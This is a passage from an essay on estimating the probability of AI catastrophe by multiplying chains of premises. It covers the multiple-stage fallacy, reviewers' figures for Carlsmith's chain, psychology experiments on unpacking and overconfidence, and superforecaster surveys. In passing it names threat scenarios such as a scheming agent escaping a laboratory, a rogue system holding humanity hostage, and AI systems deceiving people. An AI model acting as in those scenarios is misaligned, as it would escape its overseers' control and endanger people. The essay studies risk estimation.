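Small disagreements about the safeguards produce large ones about the total. The pessimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and so ends up with a risk 6,561 times as high. A single person's uncertainty also widens. Someone who thinks each safeguard has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should put the risk anywhere from 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which appears to be a slip.)

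Cappelen and colleagues argue that their approach makes optimists explain how humanity will survive, when they might otherwise only criticise stories of disaster. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To keep the risk at 5% or less, someone who sees an 80% chance that at least one of the first two safeguards works must see at least a 75% chance that one of the other two does. Cappelen and colleagues consider this quite a strong commitment.

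Listing the ways to survive may help people think of things they had overlooked, but it doesn't answer Soares's objection. Although the list is about survival, the calculation is still a chain that ends in catastrophe, with one premise for the failure of each safeguard. Two safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working give a 75% chance that at least one works, and two at 55% give about 80%. An estimator who hedges by putting each of the four safeguards near 50% will therefore get a risk near 5% without being confident about any of them. A fifth safeguard at 50% would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 3.1%.

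### When a long chain is justified

Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a short chain of premises can hide this. Someone asked directly whether AI will disempower humanity may picture one vivid sequence of events and forget how many steps it contains. Carlsmith argues that even if multiplying many probabilities introduces bias, another method isn't necessarily better. He regards three premises as close to the minimum: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to deal with it. He thinks people can have largely separate doubts about each.

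Carlsmith thinks an argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, meaning the number of separate things that must go a certain way for its conclusion to hold. A good list of premises matches that number. Soares agrees that some arguments are conjunctive and others aren't, but he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so Carlsmith has split the wrong outcome into premises. The two therefore disagree about the world as well as about method, and no rule about the ideal number of premises can settle their disagreement.

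Adding premises makes an outcome seem less likely, but listing alternative routes to it can mislead in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* makes this point about estimates of the chance that at least one of several events occurs. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 65%. If each should have been 5%, the right answer is 40%, so overestimating each route by 5 points has added 25 points to the total.

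People disagree about which mistake is more common. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multi-stage estimates are systematically too low, though its author is only 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct. For a particular chain, an estimator can at least check whether each premise is required and whether the reasons for its probability still apply if the earlier premises are true.

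### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

In early 2026 two writers argued about these checks. The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. His review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He added roughly 8% for other ways people might use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

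He multiplied five probabilities to get 2.6%. He gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that the training that companies would do anyway fails to align them, and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods also fail if that training does. He then gave a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and an 80% chance that the systems can defeat humanity.

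He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, since each figure assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He thought Silver's mistake was different, because Trump's success in the early stages made success in the later ones very likely, whereas misaligned AI might fail to kill everyone even if there had been no warnings. He pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. Even five stages at 90% each give a combined probability of only 59%.

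Max Harms, who works at the same institute as Soares, replied that conditioning on the earlier stages only in principle isn't enough. One of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for expecting sophisticated methods to work at the third stage was that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but that stage is reached only if reinforcement learning has already failed. Harms called this double counting and suggested merging the two alignment stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

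The merger leaves the total at 2.6%, because two stages that each fail 30% of the time fail together 9% of the time. The total changes only if the blogger would have answered the merged question differently. If he had given a 70% chance that some alignment method would work, the total would have been 8.6%. If he had kept both stages but lowered the more sophisticated methods' chance of success from 70% to 40%, because some of his reasons had already failed, the total would have been 5.2%. So the double counting, if real, could easily have halved his estimate.

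The fifth stage may also overlap with an earlier one. Harms suggests in a footnote to *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the same essay on another forum, that if humans have some special quality AI can't beat, then superintelligence is impossible, which the first stage already covers. He adds that the stages leave out routes to catastrophe such as the gradual loss of human influence, or a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage while all the others behave well.

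Bentham's Bulldog had also recommended taking "the outside view on each step", which roughly means judging a step by how uncertain such claims usually are. Harms answered with a chain that ends in survival. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years. That seems generous for any particular year, but the chance of surviving all hundred is 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. This chain makes catastrophe look likely using the same approach that made it look unlikely in the five-stage chain.

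Harms later accepted that he might have read one stage too narrowly. He had taken the default training to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. A reader suggested that the blogger meant present alignment methods in general, and Harms conceded that, if so, much of that part of his reply might fail. The difference matters for comparing paradigms because a stage that depends on one training method can't appear in the chain for a paradigm that doesn't use it. Harms thinks several paradigm shifts may come before superintelligence and make human feedback obsolete.

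### How hedging affects a comparison

Comparing two paradigms doesn't remove the bias, even though an estimator who hedges will hedge on both, as the earlier worked example shows. Suppose the figures there are what the estimator believes, but she reports each one halfway between her belief and 50%.

| Premise | A, believed | A, reported | B, believed | B, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 80% | 65% | 50% | 50% |
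| Alignment | 40% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Harm | 65% | 57.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 72.5% | 95% | 72.5% |
| Product | 7.9% | 5.5% | 2.85% | 3.3% |

The estimated risk falls under A and rises under B, so the difference shrinks from 5.05 percentage points to 2.2, and the ratio from 2.77 to 1.68. If she hedged completely by giving every premise 50%, both estimates would be 3.1%.

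The ratio shrinks because moving a figure halfway to 50% is the same as halving it and adding 25 points. Halving both paradigms' figures doesn't change their ratio, but adding 25 points to both brings it closer to 1. For incentives, halving turns 80% and 50% into 40% and 25%, which keeps the ratio at 1.6. Adding 25 points then gives 65% and 50%, a ratio of 1.3. Hedging on disempowerment and catastrophe doesn't affect the ratio, because the two paradigms share those figures.

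The difference doesn't always shrink. If disempowerment had a 10% probability under both paradigms instead of 40%, hedging would raise that figure to 30%. A's risk would rise from 2.0% to 3.7% and B's from 0.7% to 2.2%. The difference would grow from 1.3 to 1.5 points, though the ratio would still fall to 1.68.

Hedging can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose two premises have probabilities of 90% and 10% under one paradigm, and 30% each under another, so both products are 9%. If the estimator moves every figure halfway to 50%, the first paradigm's risk becomes 21% and the second's 16%. So we can be sure that hedging understates the ratio only when one paradigm is at least as dangerous as the other on every premise, as A is in the example.

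An estimator may also hedge more about a paradigm she knows less well. If she reported her real beliefs about A and hedged only on B, the ratio would be 2.42. The distortion would be worse for an unfamiliar paradigm with several very unlikely premises. If her real figures for B were 10% for both incentives and alignment, hedging would raise each to 30%, and the two premises together would appear nine times as likely as she believes.

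Using different numbers of premises for the two paradigms adds another error. Bentham's Bulldog's two alignment stages multiply to a 9% chance of failure. If an estimator used both stages for language models but only one for brain emulations, and gave each stage a 30% chance of failure, emulations would look more than three times as dangerous on alignment solely because of how she had divided the question. If one paradigm does have an extra safeguard, she needs to explain why and check that it would work in cases where the first had failed.

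The direction of the chain also changes the size of the gap. Suppose paradigm A has Soares's illustrative figures for survival, 50%, 75% and 60%, and B has 60%, 90% and 70%. If survival requires all three conditions and nothing else, the risk is 77.5% under A and 62.2% under B. B is still safer, but the ratio is only 1.25 and the difference is 15 percentage points, three times the difference in the worked example. An estimator who finds B safer with both kinds of chain has some reason to trust the ranking, but she can't quote the ratio from one chain until she has explained why the other gives a different level of risk.

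## What experiments and past forecasts show about breaking up a question

According to the theory of the multiple-stage fallacy, people overlook routes to an outcome, update too little, and avoid extreme probabilities. Psychologists began testing habits like these in the 1970s, using questions about cars, the weather and causes of death. Their results support the first claim well but count against the last.

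### Missing branches in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked college students why a car might not start. One group saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems, and estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Their later review, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the average answers.

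| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

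The students who saw the first pruned tree moved about six percentage points to "all other problems" when they should have moved 39, and they spread the rest over the branches they could see. Car mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did somewhat better. Thirteen saw the full tree, and the 16 who saw the first pruned tree gave "all other problems" 21.5% when they should have given it 44.1%. In another study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

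The most likely reason is that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily they can think of it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this explanation against two others and concluded that this habit broadly threatens estimates of likelihood. Unclear categories made the problem worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust completely.

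An estimator who has worked through six premises faces the same difficulty when she estimates the risk from routes the premises leave out. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these. If that were too low by the same factor as the first student group's answer, the right addition would be 3 to 7 points, and his total would be 8% to 12% instead of 6% or 7%. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the factor carries over from cars to AI.

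Overlooked routes to catastrophe can also distort a comparison. If people have written far more about how language models could go wrong than about how brain emulations could, the tree for emulations will be missing more branches, and emulations will look safer than they should. One remedy is to make a single list of routes and ask about each one under both paradigms.

### Splitting a possibility into parts

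Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches, though merely adding detail to the tree had little effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain results of this kind by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

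P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support for a description, roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. "Death from an accident" describes the same event as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer description usually has more support because it reminds people of cases they would have missed. Suppose the support is 2 for "an accident" and 8 for "any other cause", which gives accidents 20%. If listing the kinds of accident raises their support to 3, the answer rises to 27%. If the experimenter lists the other causes instead, and their support rises to 10, accidents fall to 17%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both directions.

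The theory is about splitting a possibility into alternatives, any one of which would be enough. A chain's premises must all be true, so the theory doesn't imply that adding premises must raise the estimate. It applies more directly to the discussion of each premise. If an estimator lists five ways an escaped AI system could gain power, she will probably raise her figure for disempowerment. Listing five ways governments could contain it will probably lower that figure. If she lists only dangers for paradigm A and only safeguards for B, she will widen the gap between her estimates before considering any evidence.

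*The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others. This conflicts with another implication of support theory, that the two add up to exactly 100%. So an estimator who judges the probability of survival and subtracts it from 100% may not get the same answer as she would by judging the risk of catastrophe directly.

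### How the listed outcomes pull an answer

People who know little about a question tend to give each outcome an equal share of the probability, and the wording affects how many outcomes they have in mind. Fox and Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 in studies with fairly small groups. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans recruited online. About half estimated the probability that next Sunday would be hotter than every other day that week, which suggests two outcomes. The others estimated the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answer was 24% for the first wording and 15% for the second, though both describe the same event.

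The table gives the average answers to all five questions about probability. The last column is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of answers.

| Question | Equal share under each wording | Average answer under each wording | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% or 26.7% | 0.25 |
| A sports result | 50% or 14% | 27.7% or 25.1% | 0.15 |
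| One of 30 shares rises the most | 50% or 3% | 19.8% or 18.0% | 0.08 |
| The hottest day is one of five named days | 50% or 71% | 56.8% or 66.9% | 0.48 |
| One of ten candidates gets a job | 50% or 10% | 59.9% or 47.5% | 0.40 |

All five averages moved towards the equal share, although the difference for the share price could easily be chance and the one for sport was borderline. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original experiments, where the standardised differences were about 0.5 to 0.9. The wording also made no clear difference when people had to choose between a certain $10 and a bet on the share price, with 21% taking the bet under one wording and 24% under the other.

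Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a model in which an answer mixes support for the event with a prior belief. In the simplest version, a person who considers n outcomes gives the answer

(1 − w) × (what the evidence suggests) + w × 1/n,

where w measures how strongly the equal share pulls. Dividing the gap between the averages by the gap between the equal shares gives a rough value of w for each of Ding and Feldman's questions. It is 4% for the share price, 8% for sport, 15% for Sunday's weather, 31% for the job and 47% for the five days. This assumes that the wording changed nothing except the number of outcomes people considered.

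A premise is usually a yes-or-no question, so the pull is towards 50% and has the same effect as hedging. The earlier hedging example moved each figure halfway to 50%, and only the largest of these five pulls is about that strong. A pull of 20%, close to their average, lowers paradigm A's risk in the worked example from 7.9% to 7.0% and raises B's from 2.85% to 3.1%. The ratio of A's risk to B's falls from 2.77 to 2.27, a noticeable distortion but much smaller than in the earlier example.

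Asking for the total risk directly has this problem too. "Will AI cause a catastrophe or not?" also suggests two outcomes, and the same pull would turn a belief of 5% into an answer of 14%. This may be one reason the people Bates surveyed gave a higher figure when asked directly than their answers to the separate questions implied.

Ding and Feldman also asked how likely each event was not to happen. The answers were mostly consistent with those to the original questions. The exception was the share price question with the 30-outcome wording. People gave the share price an 18% chance of rising the most, but their answers to the opposite question implied 24%. This question had the lowest probabilities of the five. When an event has a low probability, an estimator should check that both forms of the question give the same risk.

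### Are people too cautious or too sure?

In other experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people used extreme probabilities freely and were often wrong. In the first, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were reasonably accurate at odds up to 3 to 1, but above that their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time instead of the 99% those odds imply. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time.

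Instruction helped only a little. Before a second experiment, 40 people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on how to match their confidence to their accuracy. They still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers, and only 83% of those answers were right. In other experiments, most people were eager to bet on their own odds, and their bets lost money.

If an estimator is too sure that a chain's premises are true, the product will be too high. For example, four premises at 99% multiply to 96%, but if each probability should be 73%, the product should be 28%. Being too sure that a premise is false would make the product too low.

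This matters more for Soares's figures than for Carlsmith's. Four of Carlsmith's six probabilities are between 25% and 75%, the range in which people in the first experiment were fairly accurate. Soares gives 95%, or odds of about 20 to 1, to two of the three premises in the short chain. In the three experiments of this kind, answers given those odds were right between 72% and 85% of the time. If his two figures were too high to the same degree, his 77% would fall to between 44% and 61%. These errors about causes of death don't show that Soares is overconfident, because he might have better reasons for his 95% than a student has for thinking that homicide is more common than suicide.

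Experts can also be too sure when they have to rely on judgement. Seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the range given for a premise's probability is too narrow, the range for the overall risk will be too narrow.

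The experiments therefore don't show that long chains always produce estimates that are too low. Someone who finds one story about AI obvious may give each of its premises a 95% probability and overestimate the risk, while someone who hedges on the same premises will underestimate it.

### The same risk in a different form

An experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor, included in a review by Slovic and colleagues, shows how much the form of an answer can affect an estimate. Four groups estimated how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. The first estimated how many of every 100,000 people affected would die. The second learned how many people were affected and estimated how many died. The third estimated how many people survived for each person who died, and the fourth learned how many people died and estimated how many survived. The table converts some of their answers into deaths per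 100,000.

| Condition | Death rate | Number who died | Survivors per death | Number who survived | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Stroke | 11,011 | 4,648 | 181 | 24,758 | 11,765 |
| Heart attack | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |

People who estimated the death rate for heart attacks put it at about 13%. Others estimated the number of survivors per death, which is a way of giving odds. Their typical answer was over 700, which implies a death rate of about 0.13%, a hundred times lower. The actual number was about five. Someone who surveys people about AI risk should therefore expect different results from "what percentage chance?" and "one chance in how many?", and shouldn't combine the answers as if they measured the same thing.

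Ratios between similar hazards changed much less with the form of the question. In all four groups' answers, heart attacks were between 0.7 and 1.2 times as deadly as strokes, although the estimates for each differed more than a hundredfold. But heart attacks were 36 times as deadly as diabetes in the second group's answers and only 2.5 times as deadly in the third's. The actual ratio was about 20. So if two AI paradigms are nearly equally dangerous, the ratio of their estimated risks may be fairly stable even when the estimates themselves aren't. If one is far more dangerous, the form of the question could hide most of the difference.

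### Trump's nomination

The standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump won in 2016. The forecast had six stages, and even odds at each would give Trump about a 1.6% chance. To reach an even chance overall with six equal stages, Silver would have had to put each at 89%, which would have sounded rash when the campaign began.

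A 2% chance comes true one time in 50, so a single result can't prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But if a forecaster who had updated properly at each stage would have said 20%, the nomination was ten times as likely on that view as on Silver's, which makes it fair evidence against his. It would be stronger evidence if people had picked the example before knowing the result. Critics of premise chains remember this forecast because it failed, and they have no need to mention the many candidates who had little chance and lost.

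### A ten-step forecast of transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a longer chain for a forecast that nobody can score yet. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They took this to mean that such systems must be in large-scale use by 2043.

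| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.74% |
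| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% | 0.40% |

They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but say they chose general steps that don't depend on a particular algorithm, to avoid missing other routes. They also adjusted each probability for the earlier steps. For instance, they think the growth in chip production would be much less likely if nobody had found a way to run AGI cheaply, and that regulation and war become more likely once AGI is close.

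The third step lowers the estimate most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and give an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as many. They think current chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. For this step to happen, AGI would therefore have to need about a thousand times less computation than a brain. With a bell curve fitted to their 80% range on a scale of powers of ten, the chance of this is about 17%, close to their 16%. If chips improved a thousandfold instead, the chance would be about 26%, and the overall estimate would still be only about 0.65%.

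New evidence can change the probabilities of particular steps long before 2043. Progress in language models mainly affects the first two, and if both became certain, the total would rise to 1.7%. Lower running costs affect the third, and if that became certain too, the total would rise to 10.4%, at the bottom of the judges' range. It would probably rise further if all three happened well before 2043, because there would be more time to build robots, chip factories and power stations. But a language model that read and wrote as well as a person wouldn't by itself settle any of the physical steps, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say it wouldn't count as transformative AGI.

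The experiments on unpacking apply most directly to the last five steps, which together give a 38% chance of avoiding every kind of derailment. An estimator asked for the single probability that "something derails AGI" might well have said less than 62%, since a list that includes an invasion of Taiwan and an engineered pandemic brings more dangers to mind. Listing the dangers could correct the estimate or distort it, depending on whether people normally underrate them. But it can't explain most of the low total, because the estimate would still be 1.1% if all five derailments were impossible.

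Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is for AI that does most of the world's work, so it also can't replace Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility. Carlsmith's date is 27 years later, and an APS system doesn't need a robot body or a low price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that cost is irrelevant to a superintelligent system that needs to do only one exceptional thing, such as design a weapon that kills everyone.

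The paradigm could also change several of their steps at once. An emulation of a trained surgeon would start with the surgeon's skills, making the second step easier. But a close copy of a brain would be hard to run on a thousandth of the brain's computation, making the third step harder. A single chain that averages over both kinds of AI hides these opposite effects.

### Asking about two paradigms side by side

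Research on causes of death gives some reason to doubt that comparing two things directly removes the biases that affect separate estimates of each. Slovic and colleagues summarise studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters considered 41 causes. In one study, participants were told the annual number of deaths from motor accidents and estimated the number for each of the other causes. In another, they saw two causes at a time and judged which was more common and by how many times. People in both studies usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they also made serious mistakes that seemed to reflect how easily they could recall examples.

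These mistakes could shrink a large ratio or even reverse it. People judged homicide to be about as common as death from stroke, although stroke killed 11 times as many people. They estimated slightly more deaths from tornadoes than from asthma, which killed 19 times as many. They generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which brought the estimates closer together.

For the same reason, a paradigm could look riskier if its dangers make a good story. A scheming agent escaping from a laboratory is easier to picture than a slow loss of human expertise, so a side-by-side comparison might exaggerate the risk from agents relative to the risk from cheap specialised programs. Asking for a ratio of the two risks would not correct this, because the vivid example would affect the ratio too.

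The order of the questions might matter too. Among the people who answered Ding and Feldman's share-price question first, the two wordings gave averages of 21.9% and 13.9%. Among those who had already answered other questions, the wording made almost no difference. The uncertainty ranges for the two results overlap, and Ding and Feldman think any effect of order was probably very small. But researchers surveying people about AI paradigms could easily guard against it by asking half the respondents about A first and half about B first. They could also have other groups estimate the risk from only one paradigm each. If respondents rated A three times as dangerous as B side by side, but the separate groups rated it no more dangerous, the researchers would know that at least part of the gap came from how they had asked.

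## How much estimators disagree, and about which premises

Wording can change an estimate of AI risk, but estimates also differ widely among people who answer the same questions. Twelve people, including philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own overall probabilities, which range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Most also gave a figure for each premise, so we can see which premises they disagree about and whether those disagreements would undermine a comparison between paradigms.

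### Twelve reviews of one chain

In the table, "product" is the result of multiplying a reviewer's figures, and "stated total" is the reviewer's own estimate of the risk by 2070.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment | Harm | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
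| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | none | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
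| Carlsmith (author) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | none | 95% | none | none | none | 77% | over 77% |

Soares's figures come from the three-premise chain. He gave 95% to its last premise, which has no column here. Wallace gave no figure for the catastrophe premise, so his product covers only the other five. The second anonymous reviewer may have misread the catastrophe premise.

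Reviewers could give a total that differed from the product of their probabilities for the premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to about 44%, but he put the risk at 65% because he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. Nine other reviewers each gave a total estimate smaller than the difference between those two figures. Lifland used his product, 30%, as his estimate for the catastrophe Carlsmith describes, and put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

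### Splitting the disagreement

Kokotajlo's product is about 108 times Garfinkel's. Taking logarithms divides that gap among the premises, as it did the gap between two paradigms in the worked example. The last column of the next table applies the same idea to the eight reviewers, other than Thorstad, who gave all six figures. Each premise's share is the covariance between the logarithms of the reviewers' figures for it and the logarithms of their products, divided by the variance of those products' logarithms.

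| Premise | Kokotajlo divided by Garfinkel | Share of the gap between them | Share of the variation among eight reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 2.57 | 20% | 20% |
| Incentives | 1.13 | 3% | 2% |
| Alignment | 5.00 | 34% | 25% |
| Harm | 1.80 | 13% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 3.17 | 25% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1.31 | 6% | 11% |

The alignment and disempowerment premises account for about half of the variation among estimates, and the incentives premise for almost none. Thorstad's estimate shows the same pattern more strongly. The product of his probabilities is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and alignment and disempowerment account for 84% of the gap on a logarithmic scale, though he is more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070.

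The estimators' reasons differ too. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power, and he distrusted the comparison with human evolution. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from other AI and control over computing power, unless progress was very sudden or many systems worked together to deceive people for a long time. The first anonymous reviewer expected early warnings to prevent great harm, but thought disempowerment 90% likely if those warnings failed to do so.

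A comparison between paradigms assumes that APS systems are feasible, which removes one of the larger disagreements. Kokotajlo's remaining five figures multiply to 57% and Garfinkel's to 1.35%, so the gap shrinks from 108-fold to 42-fold. The order of the reviewers also changes. Wallace looks more optimistic than Carlsmith because his total of 2% is less than half of Carlsmith's, but it is that low only because he gave feasibility by 2070 a 10% chance. Given feasibility, his figures imply a risk of about 17%, more than twice Carlsmith's 7.9%.

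Some apparent disagreement about danger may really be about which paradigm will arrive. Wallace suspected that people would need to understand an AI system's goals to build an APS system at all, and doubted that they would teach it goals with anything as crude as training data. Garfinkel asked how much difference it would make if developers built AI from separate modules. Both were picturing systems somewhat unlike a large neural network trained on examples.

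Two people can agree on the risk from each paradigm and still give different totals because they disagree about which will come first. Suppose both accept the worked example's figures of 7.9% for A and 2.85% for B. If one gives A a 90% chance of coming first and the other gives it 10%, their estimates of overall risk given feasibility are 7.4% and 3.4%.

### Good Judgment's superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's questions to its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and updated their forecasts. The table gives their median answers from the last round, in May 2023, and the running product down each column.

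| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment | 40% | 58% | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| Harm | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Their medians imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does roughly a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. Almost all the disagreement is about what happens after such damage.

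When the superforecasters estimated the overall risk directly, their median answer was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the premises. The gap doesn't have to be a mistake, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters each give 90% to one of three premises and 10% to the other two, and each picks a different premise for the 90%. Each forecaster's product is 0.9%, but the median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 0.1%. If each had instead given 90% to two premises and 10% to one, again with a different premise singled out, each product would be 8.1%, while the medians would multiply to 73%. The superforecasters may also have had reasons for their overall answer that the premises didn't capture.

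The superforecasters gave a higher number when the question was framed differently: a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The later end date allows another 130 years for a disaster, and the assumption excludes cases where AGI doesn't arrive by then. They gave AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the two answers together imply a 2.4% chance that it arrives by 2070 and then causes a catastrophe by 2200. They had given APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070. Carlsmith accepted that the 40% and 80% figures are compatible, since the definitions of AGI and APS systems differ, but wasn't sure that the definitions justified such a large gap.

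He lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he didn't know how far to trust their probabilities alone on questions about events decades away, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. He considered the catastrophe premise largely an ethical question, on which a forecasting record counts for less.

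But he couldn't ignore the superforecasters altogether. If a higher figure from them would have made him more worried, a lower one had to make him at least somewhat less worried. He also recognised that a good forecaster's skill may lie in weighing considerations, which is hard to see in a written argument, so the superforecasters could be right even if their stated reasons seemed weak to him.

### What two months of argument changed

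People might disagree like this because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. A 2022 forecasting tournament was a first test of this explanation. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters had four months to discuss threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. One participant later complained that there was hardly any arguing in their subgroup.

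The organisers therefore tried again with fewer people and more supervision. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI debated 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The participants read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated one-hour video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

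| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The organisers had chosen the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far opinions differ in general. The gap's persistence is more informative. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the public and political response to the language model GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered them.

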